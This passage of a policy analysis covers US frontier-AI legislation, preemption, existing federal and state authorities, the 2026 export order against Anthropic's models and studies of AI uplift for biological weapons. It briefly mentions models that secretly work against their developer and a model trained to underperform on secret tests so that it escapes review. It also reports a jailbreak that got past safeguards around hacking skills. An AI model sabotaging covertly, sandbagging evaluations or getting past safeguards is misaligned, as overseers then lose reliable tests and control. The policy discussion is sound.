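No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Opponents of a strong regulator can reasonably object that if the Secretary made a mistake and let the order lapse, the company could lose six weeks of work without a judge ever considering the case. The justification for delaying review is that a judge who paused a correct order for even a few days might allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The Secretary also can't keep a company shut down by issuing repeated provisional orders, because a second order on the same conduct requires materially different facts.

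Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from informal threats, but if the Secretary refused to act, no one else in the executive branch could do so on that ground unless another law expressly referred to this section. The Homeland Security shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would need such a reference to remain in effect alongside this bill.

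### An office created in one line

The bill gives nearly all the routine work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the evaluators and read the incident reports. Critics soon noticed that the bill contains little about this position. Only an entry in the list of definitions creates it, and that entry has the Commerce Secretary make the appointment, whereas the department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. No section establishes an office for the Under Secretary, authorises a budget or permits paying technical experts more than the usual federal salary. The fees the bill allows cover only the cost of registration.

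The same two sponsors had taken much more care in their June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, CAISI would have licensed the evaluators under that draft. It would have had $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, special authority over hiring and pay, and fees from evaluators and developers. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, perhaps because of committee boundaries. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If both became law as written, the department could have experts in one office and legal powers in another.

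The deadlines make this worse. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the law's passage to issue three sets of rules and take public comment on each. The rules would cover safety plans, evaluators, and which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. If the office took three months to find its head, it would have about three months left to hire staff, publish drafts, and read and answer the comments.

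Missing that deadline could delay the bill's main safeguard. A very large developer does not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the office first licenses one that is free to take on the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. A slow office, or one whose head disliked the law, could therefore put off the requirement indefinitely without breaking any rule on licensing.

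On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision replaces the one-line post with an Office of AI Security, led by an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but a confirmed official with an office has a firmer position than an appointee without one. The revision also adds corrective orders for cases where a report is bad but there is no emergency. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Congress would have to appropriate money for the office separately.

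### The other designs

The proposals that compete with Trahan's are more alike than their titles suggest. Few would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, and several would use outside reviewers. They differ mainly in who could stop a model and how.

| Proposal | Body | Who is covered | Which risks | Approval before release? | Who tests or reviews | What the government can order |
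|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Existing: Energy Department | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Loss of control, weapons and wider harms | In effect, yes | Energy Department programme | No release without compliance; fines |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Existing: CAISI | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | No | Evaluators licensed by CAISI | Fines; injunctions through the courts |
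| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New office in Commerce | Three tiers of developer above 10^26 operations | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Licensed evaluators | Emergency suspension; corrective orders in Trahan's revision |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | Not named in the announcement | Frontier laboratories | Serious and immediate danger | None announced | Outside reviewers | Emergency stop; fines |
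| AI Kill Switch Act | Existing: Homeland Security | Systems with over $100 million in computing cost and $500 million in yearly revenue | Dangers that warrant a shutdown | No | Homeland Security decides when to act | Shutdown; fines |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Existing: Commerce Department | The largest developers | Near-term mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | No | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A halt, if a judge agrees |

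The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety plans, incident reports, fines and "targeted emergency authority". Beyer said they were still taking advice on the text, so the outline is hard to compare with a finished bill like the FRONTIER Act, whose worst problems are in its details.

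The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models within 30 days. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and can handle secret tests, but it does not specialize in biology. The deadline is a sensible response to the fear that a regulator will delay safe models for months. It would do little to prevent delays if companies had to wait for an unfinished review, but if they could go ahead after 30 days, an overworked reviewer would let dangerous models through.

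Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would build her framework around NIST. That would use the government's existing testers, because CAISI is part of NIST. But NIST has long relied on industry's cooperation and has little experience of punishing companies. Giving it enforcement powers might make companies less willing to share information with it, which is one reason to leave testing at NIST and put enforcement elsewhere.

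Jayapal's National AI Charter Authority would give permission to companies rather than to individual models. A chartered company would not have to wait for a decision on every release, which avoids much of the delay that critics of licensing fear. But withdrawing a charter threatens the whole business, and a regulator might hesitate to do that over one dangerous model. A charter system would therefore also need smaller penalties and a way to stop a single model.

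Two of the companies that would have to obey these rules have joined the debate. Anthropic's draft lets only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, which excludes state attorneys general. The government would have to persuade a judge before a model is halted, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the company must later persuade a judge that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, so speed may not be the main difference. Proof is the harder problem, because the government would need strong evidence about a model that its developer understands far better. This burden of proof favours companies like Anthropic, although it would also restrain a Commerce Secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

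OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. A company that faces several state laws has a commercial reason to want a single federal one, so support for national rules may partly be support for removing state rules, though the request may still be sincere.

### The dispute over state law

Preemption has been more contentious than any of the powers above. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Those it lists as objecting to preemption include the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

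The July bill is narrower. It bars states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the bill's targets. Her office says the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so it would displace state laws permanently unless Congress changed the law.

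The clause may also block more state law than the federal duties replace. It covers state rules on reporting safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a smaller developer to report a stolen model, even though no federal rule would require that report.

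*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects to preemption and says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. The bigger problem, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, is that the bill lacks the June draft's job protection for whistleblowers, so an engineer who reported a loss of control to the government could still be fired for it.

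Supporters of preemption want to avoid what the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte calls a "patchwork" of state rules. Following fifty sets of rules would be a serious burden for ordinary software companies, but this argument is weaker for a company that spends billions on AI development, especially if the state laws are similar. A better argument is that a developer might be unable to obey every state if they issued conflicting orders about the same model.

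The case against preemption depends on how good the federal office turns out to be. Trahan's office says state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law, so "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". This would only partly make up for a weak federal office, because the attorneys general could sue a company that published no safety plan but could not enforce standards that the federal office had never written.

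Trahan's revision makes the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum. A state could require incident reports within 24 hours even though the federal limit is 72 hours, but the federal limit would override a state limit of 15 days. The SAFE AI Act would also set a minimum. Maloy supports it partly because it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards, so Republicans do not all agree on whether federal law should override stricter state rules.

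### What could pass

Trump's position on a bill will matter more than the filibuster. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and Democrats will have 56, so if they all agree, a bill he is willing to sign needs only four Republican senators. Overriding his veto would take far more.

Preemption is the most obvious concession Democrats could offer in return for binding rules, and a floor would leave them little preemption to offer. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. A floor would make the bill protect better against a weak federal office, but would probably make it harder to enact. Democrats flipped six governorships in November, bringing their total to 30. If their states pass stricter AI laws, companies will have more reason to accept a tough federal regulator in exchange for uniform rules.

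The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. In August, Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Because the bill's two main authors now disagree about its text, the serious attempt to pass it will probably come in the new Congress.

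Committees will then compete to run it. As a single bill, the June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A special committee on AI could combine the work, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Since then, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions.

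This rivalry affects the choice of regulator. Different committees oversee the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the NSA, and a bill strengthens the committees that oversee the agency it chooses. Members may therefore favour an agency because their own committee would supervise it, whether or not it is best able to judge a frontier model.

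## What existing agencies and general rules can already do

Congress would not have to choose a regulator if the government already had the powers it needs, and the Trump administration comes close to taking that position. In its framework of 20 March 2026, the administration advised Congress against creating "any new federal rulemaking body". It did ask Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and make plans to deal with the dangers, partly by consulting developers. An agency with that capacity could recognise a dangerous model, but the framework proposes no power to act against one.

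The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. If Congress followed all of this advice, only existing federal agencies could set binding rules on how companies build and test frontier models, using laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes.

### Voluntary access under the June executive order

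Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a scheme for giving the government early access to certain AI models, and developers can decline at every step (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The scheme starts with a classified test of a model's hacking skill. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

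The length of the government's access was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, but the public may not get it until later, so the government could have more than a month to find a problem before general release.

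The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". So officials cannot use the order itself to set up a licensing scheme, but they keep whatever powers Congress has given their departments in other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two models.

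The order also covers a narrow range of risks. Its test measures only skill at cyberattack, so a model that could guide somebody through growing a pathogen would fall outside the scheme if it were mediocre at hacking. This gap matters more for models built specifically for biology than for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the scheme would also leave gaps if a major developer refused to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for this work.

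The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, because these partners get the most advanced models first and nobody can currently tell why one organisation qualifies and another doesn't.

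The secrecy goes beyond the test. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary scheme, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the document in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government has a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. It is harder to see why it should hide the procedure, including what happens after a model gets a worrying score.

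Some lawyers doubt the scheme is really optional. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it "voluntary in form" but describe it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicts that taking part may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses could damage its reputation and draw closer scrutiny from national security officials.

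### What the other authorities can compel

The June order is one of several tools the government could use without a new agency. Some let officials test a model, some let them keep it off the market, and others only let them penalise a company after something has gone wrong.

| Authority | Can it compel tests? | Can it stop a release? | Can it punish a developer afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No, access is voluntary | No | No |
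| CAISI agreements | No, access is voluntary | No | No |
| Energy Department laboratories | No, access is voluntary | No | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | No | No |
| Defense Production Act | It can compel reports of test results | No clear power | Only for failing to comply |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | It can demand records, and a settlement can require audits | Only through a court or a settlement | Yes |
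| Export controls | Only as a condition of a licence | Yes, for foreign users | Yes, for unlicensed exports |
| White House Accord | No | No | No |
| State frontier AI laws | No, though Illinois will require compliance audits | No | Yes |

CAISI is the closest thing the government has to a specialist in frontier models, but it can test them only if their developers agree. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and other companies also agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

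CAISI has since become less open. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most of the pending bills and proposals use the old name. If the centre warned an official about a dangerous model, that official would still need another law to act under.

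Developers can also release models that the Energy Department's laboratories have never seen. The laboratories' scientists work on nuclear weapons and hold the necessary security clearances, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct when most private testers cannot. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells the Energy Secretary and the heads of several security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing and research. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further and stop developers from releasing models that the laboratories have not seen.

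CISA, part of Homeland Security, can issue "binding operational directives" that require civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws, but it can't use them to make AI companies fix their models. The June order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better cyber defences. Unlike rules for American developers, these defences make a hospital safer whichever country's model an attacker uses.

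The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems, but it might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's sponsors introduced it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. An internal test of an unreleased model could therefore be exempt for both reasons.

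The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more power to compel companies. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it. Biden's order on AI used the act to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. So a president can impose some binding duties on frontier developers without a new agency or a new AI law. But Biden's requirement gave officials no power to hold back a model that did badly on the tests, and it ended when Trump revoked the order. A later president could bring it back, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act's powers, most of which are temporary.

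The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A developer that advertised safety tests it never ran would be deceiving its customers. The ban on unfair practices is broader. It covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so the commission can sometimes act before an injury occurs. It can demand documents and testimony, ask a court to halt a practice, and insist on years of outside audits as a condition of a settlement. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos.

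In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation could uncover records that the companies would never have published. But nobody has to show the FTC a model before releasing it, and its cases often take years. Because the FTC is a consumer protection agency, its lawyers would have to fit a risk of mass death into a legal test that weighs injury to consumers against the benefits of a product. The FTC would be most useful against a company that lied about its safeguards, and much less useful against one that admitted they were weak.

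### Promises under the White House Accord

The September 2026 accord was meant to cover some of this ground by voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticized it in detail in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The accord's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and goes on to list four layers of controls and audits. Because the sentence states only a belief, a company that did none of this would not have broken a promise. The signers use "will" only at the end, when they commit to meeting regularly to establish standards.

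Trump called the accord "morally binding". The former official answers that it leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead as before. Agreements with the foreign investment committee must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, which shows that the government can write stricter agreements when a statute requires them.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, though there is no penalty for missing them. By the end of December, they are to hire an auditor and announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to computer systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a committee of each board review compliance by the same day.

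The accord has achieved something. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators and said the work supported its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

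Depending on the work, these evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can question the engineers. The June order mentions only access to the models. So a voluntary arrangement can produce closer inspection than the government currently gets. However, OpenAI picked the evaluators and agreed on the scope with them, and the accord would not prevent it from ending the arrangement. OpenAI made these agreements under heavy political pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that pressure may fade. None of the signatories has to match what OpenAI did.

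### State laws and a state lawsuit

States have already passed binding rules on frontier AI, which no federal agency enforces. The lawyer Jonathan Tam summarises four such laws. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

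A state law of this kind can have national effects. Anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes in California, and a company that sets up a system for reporting incidents to the state could also report them to the federal government at little extra cost.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, decide how to manage the risks. They must disclose what they are doing, and public bodies can check their claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later. But the officials who carry out the law still have a lot to decide, including how detailed a safety framework must be and which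 incident reports deserve urgent attention.

The weakness of SB 53 is that it mostly holds companies to their own plans. If a developer publishes a weak plan and follows it, the state has little basis for demanding a better one and can't block a model's release because the plan is poor. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Illinois's audits will make it harder for developers to ignore their published plans, but compliance audits don't show whether a plan is good.

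General law can go further. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that endangers the community (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

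Bonta is seeking more than a fine. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. This is good evidence for opponents of a new agency, because it shows that a state can seek protection against future harm under laws that are not about AI. But Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the case could take years. If he wins, a judge with no technical staff will supervise one company's tests while its competitors continue as before.

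### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

Unlike these tools, export controls can stop a dangerous model quickly, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026. It had just released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Mythos 5 as the more capable cybersecurity system on which Anthropic built Fable. Safeguards were supposed to keep Fable's users from accessing the underlying model's dangerous hacking skills.

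Then an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the reported danger was that users could find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. It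 said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared.

Withdrawing Anthropic's models did little for security if the company was right, because an attacker could use a competitor's. If Sacks was right, the government had found out too late, since the model was already on sale. Either way, a test before release would have been more useful, but officials had only just begun to design the voluntary scheme under the June order.

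The letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, but gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

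#### The legal grounds and the doubts about them

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials do not have to publish the letter or ask for public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

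Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

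Among other doubts, lawyers questioned what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein thinks a model's parameters are the most natural fit for export law, but customers never receive them because the model stays on the company's servers. A control on the parameters alone would therefore have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem. The department could instead treat the model's dangerous answers as technology. But the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown says the letter did not identify that item.

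It is also unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. When a lawyer in Canada asks Fable a question, only the conversation crosses the border. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

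The second legal ground did not easily support a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services. But the regulation covers particular countries, and the department applied it to all foreigners. Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible on its face, so calling the order plainly illegal would go too far.

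Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond what the statute allows. The department withdrew the order soon afterwards, leaving the court little time to decide. The next company to receive such a letter will face much the same uncertainty about whether the statute allows it.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable in place. Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, he ended the 18-day restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

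Lutnick credited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reports. Bove (2026) adds that Lutnick described the two weeks of work with the company as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not test a model against that standard.

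On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The step was formally voluntary, but it is hard to refuse such a request from a government that has just forced a competitor to switch off its best models.

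#### What each side can take from the case

Opponents of a new agency see the case as the best evidence that the government can already act. Officials sent a letter on a Friday evening, and two of the world's most capable models were offline within hours. The officials did not need a new statute or a staff of AI regulators. The company then strengthened its safeguards, and the episode ended in less than three weeks, possibly sooner than a licensing agency could have reviewed a single application.

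But the order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' citizenship. With such checks, it could have obeyed the order and kept selling Fable to any American, including criminals. Developers now have a strong reason to build these checks, since a company that has them would lose only its foreign customers next time. The same law would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally with American staff.

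Supporters of an agency can also point to the lack of any stated safety standard, which left Anthropic and its competitors unable to look up what level of hacking skill was too high or how strong a safeguard had to be. Just Security proposes that the department publish guidance on the threat and the steps that would remove it. It adds that the department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the standards and the process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

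Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and they may have had information about Fable that they could not share. But a published standard would have let outsiders compare Anthropic's treatment with that of its competitors.

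Anthropic does not oppose the power in principle. A few days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government issued the order without an outside assessment or those protections.

A sceptic of all regulation could draw the opposite lesson, that an administration willing to stretch an export law against a company it was quarrelling with would use a clearer power more often. That worry is reasonable, and a better statute would only partly remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have lost the same 18 days to a provisional order, with almost no chance of a court hearing in that time. But the Commerce Secretary would normally have had to warn the company first. He would also have needed evidence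 of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to find if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed.

Even then, the Secretary might have been able to send the export letter instead. The bill makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the letter of 12 June relied on a different risk, that foreign intelligence services would obtain the technology. If Congress wanted the published standard to govern such cases, it would also have to amend the export law.

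## How much AI helps someone trying to make a biological weapon

In the dispute over Anthropic's model, experts could check whether attack code worked, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Researchers therefore measure how much AI helps people with parts of the work, and they disagree about how much that help would contribute to making a complete weapon.

An attacker would have to make a plan, obtain the material, do the laboratory work and release the result. Let p₀ be the chance that a person completes some part of this with the internet alone, and p₁ the chance that the same person completes it with AI as well. Researchers report uplift, the help AI adds, as either the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀, and the choice can make the same result seem large or small. Going from one in a million to four in a million quadruples the chance, as does going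 from 20% to 80%, but the differences are three in a million and 60 percentage points. For a single attacker, only the second change matters much, but if a million people tried, the first would mean three more successes on average.

If the stages are independent, an attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so help can make the most difference at the stage where the attacker is most likely to fail. For someone with an 80% chance of making a workable plan, perfect advice on planning would multiply the overall chance by only 1.25. If the same person has a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, perfect help there would multiply it by 20.

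It matters which stage of making a weapon a study measures. Knowledge tests put questions to a model, or to a person using one, and count the correct answers. In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. In a laboratory study, people do the physical work with harmless materials. Knowledge tests are quick and easy to repeat on every new model, but they are the furthest of the three from an actual attack.

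The risk also depends on whom the AI is helping. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the biological expertise. Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people, and he also worries that trained people could do more damage than before. Novices are far more numerous but need help with nearly everything, while a trained group may need help with only one or two steps.

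Most of the evidence concerns chatbots, which explain and troubleshoot. Specialised biological design tools learn from DNA or protein data and propose new sequences, so they could help someone design an organism not found in nature. These tools would be of little use to a novice who can't grow an ordinary virus.

### Knowledge tests and planning exercises

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early exercise for RAND, a policy research institute, in which teams of experts played terrorists planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot, according to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, and RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk.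 Walsh (2024) counted 15 teams of three and warned against treating the result as conclusive. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

OpenAI ran a similar study of 100 people in the same period. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, GPT-4 gave them at most a mild improvement over the internet, and that improvement could easily have been due to chance. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

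The evidence changed in April 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about failed experiments. A typical question describes how somebody has been growing a virus and asks for the most likely problem. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

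These scores contradict the argument that chatbots only repeat what anyone can find in a textbook, because the questions were meant to cover knowledge that colleagues pass on in person. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The test must also be measuring something other than whether a person can do the work, since virologists who score 22% still grow viruses for a living.

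A model's score also doesn't show what an ordinary user can do with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with either AI or only the internet, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task under one condition. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

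Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, though the data are consistent with a true ratio between 2.63 and 6.87. On three of the four question sets with expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI outscored the experts. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they were.

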